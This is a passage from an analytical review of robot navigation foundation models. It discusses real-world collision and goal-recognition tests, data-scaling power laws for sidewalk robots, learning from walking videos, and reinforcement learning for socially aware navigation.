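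The corridor figures could also mean that NoMaD's problem was recognising the goal more than steering. Its runs ended on average only 0.56 metres from the goal, after 5.25 metres of driving on a 3.7-metre route, and it never signalled that it had arrived. The route led towards a cardboard box, so NoMaD may have failed to stop and driven into the box or something near it. CrossFormer's runs ended after 2.34 metres with a spread of only 4 centimetres, which suggests that it hit the same thing each time, well before the goal.

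NoMaD collided less often in the office loop than in the corridor, in 2 of 10 runs, even though the loop is longer and more cluttered. The corridor result therefore can't be a general measure of how often NoMaD hits things. GNM had no collisions in the corridor but collided in 5 of 10 runs in the office. Collision counts also don't account for how far each robot drove. NaviBridger averaged 10.7 metres before its runs ended and collided roughly once every 12 metres, while ViNT collided about once every 325 metres.

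Avoiding a collision didn't guarantee success. In every office run that didn't end in a collision, the model signalled that it had reached the goal, but ViNT finished 3.5 metres away on average and NoMaD 7.2 metres away.

Earlier tests make these results harder to interpret. *CARE* (2025) reports that NoMaD and ViNT each completed all ten runs without a collision in a familiar setting, on a small wheeled robot and in conditions close to those their developers had used. The Montreal corridor was an ordinary indoor place, but Bunker isn't among the robots listed for GNM's data. The corridor test was therefore "familiar" only in its surroundings, and the change of robot and camera could account for some of the failures.

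Ren and colleagues had found the opposite ranking in a simulated building with unmapped obstacles. ViNT succeeded in 28% of runs, NoMaD in 32% and NaviBridger in 88%, with averages of 1.58, 1.32 and 0.41 collisions per run. They had trained all three models on the same data, whereas Guerrier and colleagues used each model as its developers had released it. One test used simulation and the other real robots, so neither result refutes the other. But a purchaser who relied on the simulated ranking would have chosen NaviBridger, which collided most often in the real office.

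### Stopping at the wrong door

In the arena, Spot had to leave a room, pass two open doors and enter the third door on the left. NoMaD and CrossFormer signalled that they had reached the goal in all five of their runs, but on average they finished about 8 and 10.6 metres away from it, respectively. GNM finished closest, at an average of 0.91 metres, but over only three runs.

The chain of pictures helps explain this kind of error. If two doorways look alike, the distance estimate can match the robot's view to a picture further along the chain, and the software then moves its estimate of the robot's position forward. Spot's built-in collision avoidance can't correct this, because the robot can stop at the wrong door without hitting anything. CrossFormer and NaviBridger seem to have wandered as well, since they drove about 30 metres on a 20-metre route.

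Repetitive surroundings didn't always cause trouble. On the two identical-looking staircases, GNM, ViNT and NoMaD signalled in every run that they had reached the goal, and they finished within about a metre of it on average. But a staircase leaves a robot few ways to go wrong, and the route was less than a third as long.

Guerrier and colleagues suggest that the shared weakness in the arena comes from the image encoder, since GNM uses a simpler one. This is possible, but GNM also differs from the other models in its later layers and training data. The researchers didn't swap encoders while keeping everything else fixed, so their results can't show which difference mattered.

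### Snow, blur and sun flare

Snow changed the appearance of the surroundings more than any other condition in the study. GNM finished an average of 1.12 metres from the goal, close to its result in the arena on a route of nearly the same length. NaviBridger finished closer to the goal in the snow than in the arena. ViNT did much worse, finishing nearly 10 metres away, because it signalled the goal too early, as did NoMaD. So whether new weather was harder than a familiar but repetitive interior depended on the model.

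For runs in which the model signalled that it had reached the goal, the team also used three measures of image similarity to compare the robot's final camera image with the goal picture. Surprisingly, ViNT, NoMaD and NaviBridger scored better in the snow. Guerrier and colleagues suggest that the open car park caused less confusion because its layout was more distinct, but they caution that weather and lighting may have affected the scores.

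A robot can get a good image-similarity score in the wrong place. ViNT's images matched better in the snow than on the doorway route, even though it finished about three times as far from the goal. Two views across a snowy car park may look alike from positions 10 metres apart. The two routes also used different robots, so the difference in distance can't be attributed to the setting alone.

For a more controlled test, the team added artificial motion blur or sun flare to the corridor pictures in the stored map, but not to the live camera images. The test therefore covers maps recorded in bad conditions, but not sun glare on the robot's camera during a run.

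This test included only GNM and ViNT, because the other models had already failed in the ordinary corridor. With clean pictures, each had signalled the goal in all three runs. With blurred pictures, GNM did so once and ViNT twice, and with sun flare, GNM did so twice and ViNT three times. The robots still ended near the goal, at average distances of 0.21 to 0.62 metres, so in this test blur did more harm to recognising the goal than to reaching it. ViNT finished slightly closer with altered pictures than with clean ones, which is probably chance.

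Guerrier and colleagues also call diffusion models fragile under distribution shift. The blur and flare tests can't support this, since they included neither diffusion model. In the snow, NoMaD did badly, but NaviBridger, the other diffusion model, came closer to the goal than ViNT, which doesn't use diffusion.

### Explanations the experiment can't separate

Guerrier and colleagues think the training data contain too few obstacles, recoveries and collisions. This is plausible because careful drivers rarely record a mistake or a recovery. But ViNT and GNM learned from similar data to NoMaD and had no collisions in the corridor, so the shortage alone can't explain why the models differed. Every Bunker run also ended at the first contact, so those runs don't show whether a model could recover. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without added recovery examples and compare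 the two versions on the same robot.

Their other explanation is that training data hasn't grown as fast as model complexity. They put GNM's training data at 70 hours and ViNT's at 80, although Shah and colleagues report more than 100 for ViNT. CrossFormer complicates this explanation, because *The One RING* (2024) puts its training set at 900,000 trajectories from 30 robots. However, much of that data shows arms handling objects, and its navigation data includes the recordings used for GNM, so the amount of navigation data may have grown much less than the total.

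Older experiments partly support the general idea. When the GNM team trained the same design on two, four and six datasets, average progress on moderately difficult indoor routes rose from 59% to 97% and then 100%, but outdoors it fell from 100% to 83% as they added data. The ViNT team also found that a more complex model could perform better without extra data. With both models trained on all their datasets, ViNT drove one small indoor robot up to 120 metres without help, compared with 60 for GNM. The Montreal experiment did not vary the amount of data and the model's complexity separately, so it can't separate their effects.

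CrossFormer may have failed simply because it ran too slowly, so that the robot acted on old images. IEEE Spectrum reported that the model was too large for the onboard chips of its developers' robots and ran from a server, only just fast enough for real-time control. Guerrier and colleagues ran a version optimised for the robots' own computers, but it may still have been too slow. They logged the computing time for every run, so their data could show whether it was.

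With so few trials, small differences between models mean little. A model that collides in a third of its runs would still have about a 30% chance of completing three runs without a collision. The contrast between ViNT's one collision and NaviBridger's nine in the office is much harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from one office and one robot. Guerrier and colleagues list the small number of trials and the absence of social navigation as limitations.

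### What follows for crowds

The office results are reason enough not to rely on one of these models alone to keep a robot away from people. A model that drives into stationary desks and door frames needs a separate system to prevent collisions, even when nobody is around. The office collision rates don't show how often a robot would hit people, because people may step into its way or out of it.

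There is also little reason to expect the ranking to hold in a busy station, because it changed between the corridor, the office and the snow. The study does not show whether diffusion helps among people, since the robots had pictures of the route to follow and never had to pass anyone on the left or the right.

Errors in goal recognition could well get worse in a crowd. People would hide doors and signs that appear in a map recorded in an empty corridor, and the distance estimate depends on matching the map images to the robot's current view. Guerrier and colleagues didn't test this.

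There is little direct evidence of how these models navigate around people. Shah and colleagues show one run in which a robot using ViNT goes around two pedestrians and reaches a goal behind them, but we can't tell from one run how often it would fail. Ren and colleagues warn that NaviBridger would need to respond more quickly or adaptively to fast-moving objects.

*Narrate2Nav* (2025) tested GNM, ViNT and NoMaD on real robots in situations such as meeting someone head-on or in a narrow passage. It counted a collision whenever the person had to yield to the robot. The three models reached the goal in roughly half of their runs across these situations. The team left a crowd scenario out of the comparison because every model, including their own, did worse there.

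## Sidewalk robots trained on data from 35 countries

Guerrier and colleagues suspected that training data had not kept pace with model complexity, but their five models differed in too many ways to test the idea. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of data more directly in *Data scaling for navigation in unknown environments*. Their main experiments used one simple model design and varied only the recordings it was trained on. Across the study, small pavement robots drove 125 kilometres autonomously in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana.

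### A driving game as a source of data

The recordings come from FrodoBots, a project in which players use a web browser to steer small four-wheeled robots along real pavements. FrodoBots Lab's *FrodoBots 2K Dataset*, an early public release, describes the game as a scavenger hunt that rewards people for driving. The robots are priced at US$299 each so that many people can afford one. The release contains about 2,000 hours of recordings from over 9,000 drives in more than ten cities, an average of about 13 minutes per drive.

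Each drive includes front and rear video, satellite positioning data, motion-sensor readings and the player's commands. It also includes two-way audio, because players can talk to passers-by through the robot. These conversations could mislead a policy trained only on images and movements, because the path may clear after a player asks someone to move.

Collecting data this way avoids some limits of the campus recordings. The player is far away, so nobody walks behind the robot, and the routes run through ordinary streets. *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the 2,000-hour release as covering varied lighting, weather and crowd conditions. But "varied" is too vague to show how dense the crowds were, and a player trying to reach a target has good reason to steer round them.

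The cheap hardware also makes the recorded actions unreliable. *Learning to Drive Anywhere with Model-Based Reannotation* (Hirose, Ignatova and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained on the raw actions perform poorly because of inexpensive position and motion sensors, wheel slip and shaking during turns, and delays between the player's command and the robot's movement. Individual robots also respond differently, and players adjust for it. After cleaning the data and removing long pauses, the team had about 700 of the 2,000 hours left.

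Even then, the actions were too noisy to imitate directly, so Hirose and colleagues trained a second model to generate better ones. It receives the current image and an image from up to seven seconds later, and generates actions that could take the robot from one place to the other. A policy for longer journeys then imitates these actions.

Relabelling may remove some good behaviour along with the noise. Suppose a player waits two seconds for a child to cross and then drives on. The relabelling model's training penalises distance from the later position at every step, so the model may replace the wait with an immediate start. The training also penalises collisions, but it estimates them from the current image, which helps only if the child is already in the way. This is an inference from the training method. Hirose and colleagues say that relabelling preserves drivers' intent, including avoiding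 pedestrians, and report successful drives in crowded settings.

Suomela and colleagues extracted 4,565 hours of usable driving, more than 500 times the length of SCAND, from a crowd-sourced collection of 8,000 hours. They grouped the driving into 161 locations in 35 countries. The locations include city streets, suburbs, parks, campuses and rural areas.

### The policy and its test routes

The policy takes the latest camera image and the position of the next goal, with no map or memory of earlier images. A pretrained vision network turns the image into a list of numbers, and a small network combines these with the goal to produce a short sequence of actions. Like GNM, the policy learns by minimising the difference between its actions and the driver's. Because each goal is a position and not a picture, nobody has to drive the route first to photograph it.

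The team tested the policies in Wuhan, Kisumu, Port Louis and Selebi-Phikwe, and excluded all four places from the zero-shot training data. The test robots were Earth Rover Zeros, the type used in the game, so the study provides little evidence about transfer to other robot bodies. Each robot sent its camera images over a 4G connection to a desktop computer, which ran the policy and returned the commands.

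The researchers divided the routes into 30 segments and counted how many each policy completed. A segment counted as a failure if a person had to take control because the policy had gone wrong, but not if they intervened because people harassed the robot or because it had to yield to a vehicle.

These exceptions make sense for comparing policies, since a bad-tempered passer-by could spoil one policy's run and not another's. But an unsupervised robot would have to deal with the passer-by and the vehicle too, so the failure rates understate how often it would need help.

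### Local recordings compared with large-scale data

One experiment compared policies trained on three sets of data. The zero-shot policy used the large dataset without any recordings from the test places. A second policy used the large dataset and local recordings, and separate local policies used only recordings from the place where they would drive.

| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Equivalent distance per intervention |
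|---|---|---|
| Large dataset only (zero-shot) | 0.86 | 116 m |
| Large dataset and local recordings | 0.67 | 149 m |
| Local recordings only | 1.86 | 54 m |

The zero-shot policy needed fewer than half as many interventions as the local policies, even though its training data included none of the test streets. Adding local recordings reduced the intervention rate by a further 22%. Large-scale data improved every measure the team reported except speed, which depended mostly on the speed each policy commanded. But the local policies were trained on far less data, and that data was also less varied, so this comparison can't separate the effects of quantity and variety.

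The result is strong for zero-shot driving, but still a long way from unsupervised use. At 0.86 interventions per 100 metres, a one-kilometre delivery would need eight or nine interventions.

The zero-shot policy failed most often by leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn at an intersection or not turning round when the next goal was behind it. Suomela and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training data record the robot's heading poorly and because a policy given only the position of its next goal can't plan beyond it.

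Neither cause has much to do with pedestrians, so the overall failure rate is a poor measure of how well the policy handles them. If, for example, 5% of failures involved a person, a policy that handled people perfectly would reduce total failures by only 5%, which could easily go unnoticed among the wrong turns.

The policies trained on large-scale data avoided obstacles and stopped for pedestrians, which the local policies didn't do. This is the study's most encouraging evidence for crowds, because nobody had programmed the robots to stop. Presumably the dataset contained enough encounters with pedestrians for the policies to learn to slow down when a person was ahead.

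The cleaning process may have made waiting harder to learn. The team removed segments in which the robot was stationary. This makes sense for parked robots, because a policy that imitated hours of parking might never move. But robots also stand still to let people pass, so the filter may have discarded some examples of drivers waiting. This is an inference, and the policy does stop, so any loss was incomplete. Short waits and the moments when drivers slowed down before stopping may have survived the filter.

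In a crowd, a robot also has to learn when to start moving again after it stops. On a quiet pavement it can wait for the pedestrian to pass, but outside a stadium another person takes her place, and a robot that has learned only to stop will freeze. An example of starting again begins with the robot standing still.

### More hours or more places

Suomela and colleagues trained 21 versions of the same policy to separate the effect of data quantity from that of data diversity. They drew the recordings from a 3,600-hour pool and varied the number of locations and the hours from each one. Every larger selection contained the smaller ones. The robots then drove each test route three times with each policy.

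In one comparison, the team varied the number of locations while keeping the total at 128 hours of driving. That total could be made up of 16 hours from each of eight locations, for example, or two hours from each of 64. Success generally rose with the number of locations. When the team instead kept the locations fixed and added hours, performance barely changed, so extra hours had apparently stopped helping by about two hours per location.

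The exception was a group of policies trained on eight locations. In Kisumu, these policies made the robots spin in endless circles, which lowered their overall success rate. Adding more locations fixed the problem. Suomela and colleagues take this as a sign that some places provide better data than others, so the number of locations is not all that matters.

Small differences between individual policies could be due to chance. Each policy made three attempts at each of 30 segments, or 90 in total. If a policy succeeds in half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and probably more, because repeated attempts at the same segment aren't independent. The trend across many policies is better evidence than a comparison of any two.

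### The power law and its limits

Suomela and colleagues then checked whether failures followed a power law, a pattern that researchers have found in other areas of machine learning. Lin, Hu and colleagues had already looked for such laws in robots that handle objects. If X is the number of training locations and Y is the failure rate, the law is

Y = βX^α, or equivalently log Y = log β + α log X.

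The second form is a straight line, so the team could fit α as its slope. With 128 hours in total, α was −0.229. Doubling the number of locations therefore gives

Y(2X) / Y(X) = 2^(−0.229) ≈ 0.853,

which means about 15% fewer failures. The constant β cancels out, so the proportion is the same whether a developer goes from 10 to 20 locations or from 30 to 60.

To halve the failures, the number of locations has to grow by a factor k for which

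k^(−0.229) = ½, so k = 2^(1/0.229) ≈ 20.6.

| Number of locations multiplied by | Failures remaining |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 21 | 50% |
| 100 | 35% |

Adding locations kept improving the results up to 64, the most the experiment tested, with no sign of levelling off. But each equal gain takes more added locations than the last. Halving the failure rate from its level at 64 locations would take about 1,300, eight times as many as the full dataset has.

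Nobody knows whether the same line continues that far. Small changes in the slope also make a large difference. If α were −0.25, halving the failures would take 16 times as many locations, and if it were −0.20, 32 times as many. The fitted line isn't exact, partly because data quality varies between places. The tests also covered only four locations, and Suomela and colleagues want the result checked in about ten times as many.

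Some failures may also have causes that data from more locations can't remove, such as a slow 4G connection or a goal behind a dead end. As other failures became rarer, these would make up more of the total and the curve would flatten, whereas a power law keeps falling towards zero as locations are added.

Research on cars suggests that a power law found in open-loop tests may not hold in closed-loop driving. For *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of model on between 10,000 and 4 million short recordings. Its error in open-loop tests closely followed a power law with an exponent of −0.188, but its overall score in closed-loop simulation did not. Safety improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. The two tests weren't fully matched, so differences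 between their scenes may explain some of the gap. The sidewalk study provides stronger evidence on this point because its power law describes real closed-loop drives.

### Making rare manoeuvres count

The players mostly drive straight ahead, which creates the same kind of imbalance that Han and colleagues had to counter in their path-following data. So Suomela and colleagues had to reweight the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, to give the less common actions more influence.

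A weighted loss has the general form

L = Σ wᵢ ‖aᵢ − π(oᵢ, gᵢ)‖²,

where aᵢ is the driver's action in example i, π(oᵢ, gᵢ) is the policy's action and wᵢ is the weight. Suppose that 95% of the examples go straight, with a turning value of 0, and 5% turn, with a value of 1. With equal weights, a policy that never turns has an average squared error of 0.05. If the weights make the two groups count equally, its error rises to 0.5. Ignoring turns has become ten times as costly, although the dataset contains no more of them than before.

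Weighting training examples by steering helps a robot learn to step round a person, because the driver has to turn, but it gives ordinary corners the same boost. If the data contain 50 corners for each sidestep, corners still count 50 to 1 after the reweighting. To change that ratio, a developer would have to find the examples in which the driver turned because of a person, and the drivers' commands don't identify them. The weighting would also make slowing down behind a family count for less, because it involves no turn.

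Extra weight also amplifies mistakes in the data. If a slipping wheel or poor compass makes 1% of the straight examples look like turns, about 16% of the apparent turns will be false, and they will have the same weight as the real ones. The problem is worse for rare manoeuvres around people, where a handful of bad labels could outnumber the good ones. Weighting can't help with situations that are missing from the data.

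### Why the simplest design did best

Suomela and colleagues trained several designs, including their own versions of ViNT and NoMaD, on 1,024 hours of data from 32 locations. Average success rates were surprisingly similar, but the simple policy did slightly better than the diffusion models, which generate actions from noise.

Their explanation is that a model flexible enough to learn both ways round a person can also learn the errors in cheap sensors and clumsy driving. A simple policy averages many of these errors away. But averaging is risky when a person is straight ahead, because combining a path to the left with one to the right can steer the robot into them. Tests in which most failures are wrong turns would hardly reveal this risk, so the ranking is weak evidence about which design would do better among pedestrians.

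The simple policy's use of a single image raises a similar doubt. The ViNT version, which also saw earlier images, did worse. Suomela and colleagues thought it relied too much on the similarity between successive images and reacted less to obstacles. Uneven frame rates and network delays may also have hurt it. But a single image shows little about how fast people are moving. A man standing at a kerb can look almost identical to a man about to step off it, so a policy that sees only the latest frame has to treat them alike. This could easily matter more in a crowd than it did on the test routes.

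Changing the image encoder made very little difference. This is weak evidence against Guerrier and colleagues' suspicion that image encoders explain poor performance. The team compared only two modern encoders, and neither was the simpler one used in GNM.

### Why more locations may not mean more crowds

Suomela and colleagues used the number of locations as a proxy for diversity because places differ in appearance, layout, route structure and the manoeuvres they require. They didn't vary or measure crowd behaviour. Their power law is good evidence about unfamiliar streets, and perhaps about the ordinary pedestrians on them. It doesn't give a failure rate for any particular crowd density, or for people who run, walk in linked rows or block the robot.

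More locations might still bring in more crowds by chance. Suppose one location in 50 includes a packed market. A random selection of 64 locations then has a 27% chance of containing none, compared with 4% for 161 locations. But the larger dataset would contain only about three such markets on average, and players might avoid them.

The finding that two hours per location were enough applies to average success on the test routes, which probably included few unusual events. Two hours are often enough to record a street's kerbs and corners, but they are unlikely to include the crowd in the 20 minutes after a match. Returning to one station at rush hour might not raise the average success rate, yet it might still produce the most useful recording for a robot that works there.

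Evidence from robots that handle objects supports this distinction. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training with one object in more scenes improved performance in unseen scenes by up to 36.5 percentage points. With unseen objects, both training methods performed worse than the starting policy, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew. With eight training tasks in each case, varied scenes helped most with new scenes and varied objects helped most with new objects. The separation wasn't complete, because varied objects helped more overall. Variety in buildings is therefore probably not a full substitute for variety in people, although the study tested scenes and objects rather than streets and crowds.

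Zheng and colleagues found that a small amount of well-chosen data can help. They picked two uncommon driving situations in which their car model did badly, and doubled the number of examples of each while keeping the whole dataset the same size. Open-loop errors in those situations fell by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling the examples reduced them by 22.8% to 32.9%. Their power law predicts that doubling the entire dataset would reduce average error by about 12%. The targeted change needed hundreds or thousands of extra recordings, compared with millions for doubling the dataset.

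Developers could do the same for a pavement robot by replacing some of the quiet driving in its training data with recordings from markets, stations and stadium exits, then testing it on both crowded and quiet routes. The car results give some reason to expect an improvement, though they come only from open-loop tests.

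## Adding social behaviour through video, simulation and reinforcement learning

Robot recordings include few encounters with dense or unusual crowds, but people on foot have filmed thousands of hours of busy streets. Several teams now train navigation models on this footage, through trial and error in simulation, or both. The footage adds places and people that robot recordings lack, and simulation adds examples of mistakes and recoveries. Neither directly shows how a real crowd would respond to the robot.

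### From walking videos to action labels

Videos filmed while walking lack the driver's commands that robot recordings usually include. CityWalker (2025), a visual navigation model by Liu, Li and colleagues, learned from about 2,000 hours of video, using the camera's estimated motion as the action label. If the camera moved forward and to the left, the model learned to do the same in that scene.

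Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, describe the conversion in detail. They cut 44 first-person walking tours into 20-second clips of 200 frames. A pretrained vision model estimates how far away everything in the picture is, and where the camera was and which way it faced in each frame. Software then fits a flat ground surface and projects the camera positions onto it, which gives the walker's path as seen from above. Each pair of successive positions gives a speed v and a turning rate ω:

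v ≈ distance moved / Δt  and  ω = change in heading / Δt.

A camera that moves 13 centimetres and turns two degrees in Δt = 0.1 seconds is travelling at 1.3 metres per second and turning at about 0.35 radians per second. The last part of the training example is the goal, a point further along the path and at least 15 metres away.

The speed labels depend on the estimate of scale, because a short step past a nearby model house can look the same as a long step past a distant real one. If the software makes the street 20% too large, every speed label is 20% too high.

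### What a walker's path can't teach a robot

A path that suits a pedestrian may not suit a robot of a different size. Wang and colleagues replayed the walkers' paths in their simulator, replacing each walker with a robot body measuring 0.7 by 0.5 metres. The robot would have avoided a collision in only 72% of the clips, hitting a pedestrian in 21% and an obstacle in 7%. Errors in the estimated positions probably explain some of these collisions, but people also turn their shoulders and brush past each other, which a rigid robot can't do.

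A robot's speed affects which manoeuvres it can make. A person walking at 1.3 metres per second can clear a metre-wide path in under a second. A robot limited to 0.5 metres per second needs two seconds, and by then someone coming towards it at walking pace has covered 2.6 metres. In real-robot trials, Wang and colleagues' main policy failed only once, when the robot was too slow to get out of an approaching person's path.

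*Social standing* is harder to measure. People treat a woman filming a walking tour as another pedestrian. If a man steps aside for her, the label records only that she walked forward, and a robot that copies her may drive at a man who doesn't step aside for robots. She can also catch someone's eye or say "excuse me", but her recorded path shows neither. People in PeRoI sometimes approached a robot or veered away from it, and walking tours can't show these reactions because they contain no robots.

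Recordings made by walkers, like those made by careful robot drivers, rarely show mistakes or recoveries. A policy that Wang and colleagues trained only to imitate the camera's motion succeeded in 55.3% of closed-loop runs on unseen videos and hit a pedestrian in 32.1%.

### Practising inside the video

Wang and colleagues got much better results by using the same videos as a simulator. From each video, they recover a map of where the ground is passable and the track of every visible pedestrian. The robot can then go anywhere, while the map stays fixed and the people walk as they did in the video. At each step, the software calculates where everything is relative to the robot. It doesn't need to generate images, because the policy receives the map and the positions and speeds of up to 20 people. The policy is small and specialised, with only 1.6 million parameters, and is not a foundation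 model.

The policy learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, gaining 5 points for reaching the goal, losing 5 for a collision and earning smaller rewards for progress. It reached its goal in 91.4% of runs, compared with 55.3% for the imitating policy. A policy that first imitated the walker and then trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 90.0%, so imitating first didn't help. The walker's choices seem to have been less useful than the streets and other people in the video.

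Training on more video also helped, especially with avoiding pedestrians. The policy hit a pedestrian in 13.5% of runs when trained on a quarter of the videos, and in 4.4% when trained on all of them. The rate of collisions with obstacles showed no steady trend. These results are better evidence about the effect of training on varied pedestrians than the sidewalk experiments, though the streets also varied between videos.

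Wang and colleagues tried to make the robot more polite by penalising it for coming within 1.2 metres of anyone, with a larger penalty the closer it came. Instead, success fell to 85.0%, pedestrian collisions rose to 11.5%, and the robot spent more time close to people. The paper doesn't explain why. The penalty may have discouraged brief, harmless passes and left the robot in places where it was harder to avoid people.

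The simulator also treats ground that the camera never saw as free, and on average only 21% of the map around the robot came from measurements. It leaves out people behind the camera, so a robot that steps back to let someone pass may learn that the space behind it is empty when another person was walking there on the real street.

### SocialNav's data and reasoning annotations

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, combined video, simulation and robot recordings in a full navigation foundation model. Its "brain" is a vision-language model with about three billion parameters, a general model that takes images and text and answers in text. A smaller network uses the brain's internal features to turn random noise into five waypoints in five steps, much as a diffusion model does. The inputs are recent camera images, the robot's recent positions and the goal's coordinates.

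| Training data | Examples | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet walking videos | 2.0 million | Estimated paths through varied cities and weather |
| Simulated scenes | 1.7 million | Planned paths along walkways, with recoveries |
| Real robots | 340,000 | Measured robot movement, including SCAND |
| Outlined images | 1.2 million | Areas where people may walk |
| Written reasoning | 825,000 | Explanations of a chosen movement |
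| General image questions | 1.0 million | Objects and spatial relationships |

The simulated recoveries address the way small errors grow in imitation learning. Guo and colleagues place the robot to one side of a good path, turn it 45 to 90 degrees away from the right direction, and provide a route that rejoins the path five metres ahead. These examples teach the model to return to a walkway, but not how to get out of a closing gap between people.

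Annotators drew the outlines by hand, marking pavements, crossings and plazas as walkable and leaving out lawns, cycle lanes and roads. A larger vision-language model wrote the reasoning. Given the images and coordinates, it explained the situation and chose one of seven movements, such as "Go Straight" or "Stay Still". In one example, the goal lies ahead and to the right across a road, and SocialNav itself generated an explanation of why the robot should first go straight over the crossing while the pedestrian light is green.

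Pedestrian datasets do not record why people took the paths they did. The explanations offer possible reasons, but a model inferred them from images, without accounts from the people themselves.

### A social reward based on walkable ground

Training has three stages. The first trains the whole model on video, simulation, outlines and text. The second freezes the brain and trains only the waypoint network on robot recordings. The third also trains only the waypoint network, using reinforcement learning in a simulated city. In this stage, the network generates waypoints with some randomness, which produces several different paths for the same scene. Training scores these paths and makes the better ones more likely.

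The main part of the score is

R_social = 2σ((d_robot − d_expert) / 0.5),

where d is a path's average distance in metres from the nearest ground that isn't walkable, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A path that keeps the same distance as the expert's scores 1. Keeping half a metre further away raises the score to about 1.46, and coming half a metre closer lowers it to 0.54. Other terms reward similarity to the expert's path, smooth movement and progress.

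No term in this formula refers to a person. The reward trains the robot to follow a social rule by keeping off flower beds and out of traffic, but it doesn't cover whom to let pass at a door or how close to come to a couple talking. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method should extend beyond walkable ground to a wider range of human conventions.

### What each source added

Guo and colleagues tested the model in nine reconstructions of parks, streets, offices and a campus, with 20 routes in each. A run succeeded if the robot came within three metres of its goal with fewer than three collisions. They also measured the share of each run's distance that was on walkable ground, but counted every failed run as zero, so the published compliance score rises with the success rate. The last column shows that score divided by the success rate, which is the average for successful runs alone.

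| Training data and method | Success | Published compliance | Compliance in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot recordings | 65.0% | 58.0% | 89% |
| With video added | 76.7% | 62.9% | 82% |
| With simulation added | 82.2% | 69.8% | 85% |
| With outlines and text added | 84.4% | 78.2% | 93% |
| With reinforcement learning added | 86.1% | 82.5% | 96% |

Adding video produced the largest gain in success rate, 11.7 percentage points, but successful runs then kept to walkable ground less often. The extra successes may have been on harder routes. People in the videos may also have cut corners and crossed roads where they liked, and the model may have copied them.

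The outlines and text improved compliance the most, but they were added together, so it is unclear whether the written reasoning helped. The measured improvement from each source also depends on the order in which the sources were added, because the last one can only fix failures that the others left.

Reinforcement learning raised success by 1.7 percentage points, or three routes out of 180. It had a bigger effect on where the robot drove. With the social term removed from the reward, success was still 84.7%, but published compliance fell to 61.4%, or about 72% of the distance in successful runs. Reinforcement learning improved social behaviour when the reward measured it, but otherwise left it worse than imitation alone had.

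### The street crossing, office park and shopping mall

In the real-world trials, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot made 20 runs in each of three places, with the same start and end points for every model.

| Model | Street crossing | Office park | Shopping mall | Total | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 9/20 | 10/20 | 8/20 | 27/60 | 45.0% |
| ViNT | 7/20 | 12/20 | 8/20 | 27/60 | 45.0% |
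| NoMaD | 9/20 | 11/20 | 10/20 | 30/60 | 50.0% |
| CityWalker | 12/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 37/60 | 61.7% |
| SocialNav | 18/20 | 16/20 | 17/20 | 51/60 | 85.0% |

Guo and colleagues report an average success rate of 62.5% for CityWalker, which would be 37.5 successes out of 60. Their counts give 61.7%. The other four averages are correct, so this is probably an arithmetic error, and it doesn't change the ranking.

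SocialNav's lead of 14 runs over CityWalker is unlikely to be chance, although repeated runs between the same two points are not fully independent. The real trials can't separate the effect of SocialNav's social data from that of its better design. The team had retrained GNM, ViNT and NoMaD on the robot recordings alone, CityWalker had its own training data, and a version of SocialNav trained only on the robot recordings was not tested in the real trials. In simulation, that version had beaten the three retrained models, with 65.0% success against 41.1% to 45.6%.

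Little evidence suggests that the crowds in these tests were harder than those in training. The simulated tests had at most six pedestrians per 100 metres of path. On a path three metres wide, that is 0.02 people per square metre, less than a tenth of the density in the older street recordings. The simulated people didn't make way for the robot, which made the test harder, but a robot could usually go round them. SocialNav's training data include SCAND, some of which comes from football crowds, so the tests were probably less crowded than parts of the training data. Guo and colleagues don't report how many people were at the crossing or in the mall.

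An open-loop test from the CityWalker project has a category for crowds, which makes up 7% of its samples. It measures the largest angle between the predicted and the human direction over the next few steps. SocialNav's average error in crowds was 7.6 degrees and CityWalker's was 12.0. Both did much worse on turns, at 20.1 and 26.6 degrees. Errors may be lower in crowds because people there mostly keep walking forward. The angle also doesn't show whether the robot would have stopped in time.

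### Why more recordings helped S2E so little

*From Seeing to Experiencing* introduces S2E, a method in which a model first learns by imitation from about 100 hours of driving, mostly recorded by robots. Tripling the training examples from 250,000 to 750,000 raised the model's success rate by only 2%. Reinforcement learning then added 15 percentage points without more recordings.

The S2E paper attributes its flat curve to the few choices involved in steering compared with writing text, which means a model soon learns what imitation can teach it. This may be true, but the extra examples may also have added little because they were much like the old ones. Suomela and colleagues found that more hours from the same locations barely helped, while new locations did. The S2E curve is plotted against the number of examples, not locations, so it doesn't show that more varied recordings would be useless.

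More recordings also seldom show what a wrong choice costs, because careful drivers avoid making one.

### Adding practice without erasing what the model knows

Reinforcement learning in simulation can damage a pretrained model. Simulated streets have simpler textures and lighting than real ones, and a vision network that adapts to them may become worse at interpreting a real camera image. S2E therefore freezes the pretrained network and trains an added copy of one component, the cross-attention layers. These layers relate possible short-term destinations, called anchors, to what the camera sees. If ψ is such a layer and Q describes the anchors, the new output is

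Q′ = ψ(Q; Θ_old) + Z(ψ(Z(Q); Θ_new)).

Z stands for simple layers whose values all start at zero. The second term is therefore zero at first, and the robot drives exactly as it did before. As training continues, these values move away from zero and the second term gradually corrects the first.

The anchors also let the model choose between passing on the left and on the right instead of averaging the two paths, because it gives each anchor its own path and probability. Among static obstacles, the imitation-trained model succeeded in 42% of runs with several anchors, and in 33% with one.

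In practice runs, the robot earns 2,000 points for reaching the goal, loses 200 for a collision and loses 10 for leaving the walkable area. Each of these events ends the run, so a robot that collides also can't earn the 2,000 points. The training algorithm, PPO, limits how far one update can change the policy. When an action turns out better than expected, PPO removes the incentive to raise its probability by more than 20% in that update.

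*From Seeing to Experiencing* compares this with several other ways of training, all tested among static obstacles:

| Training method | Success | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
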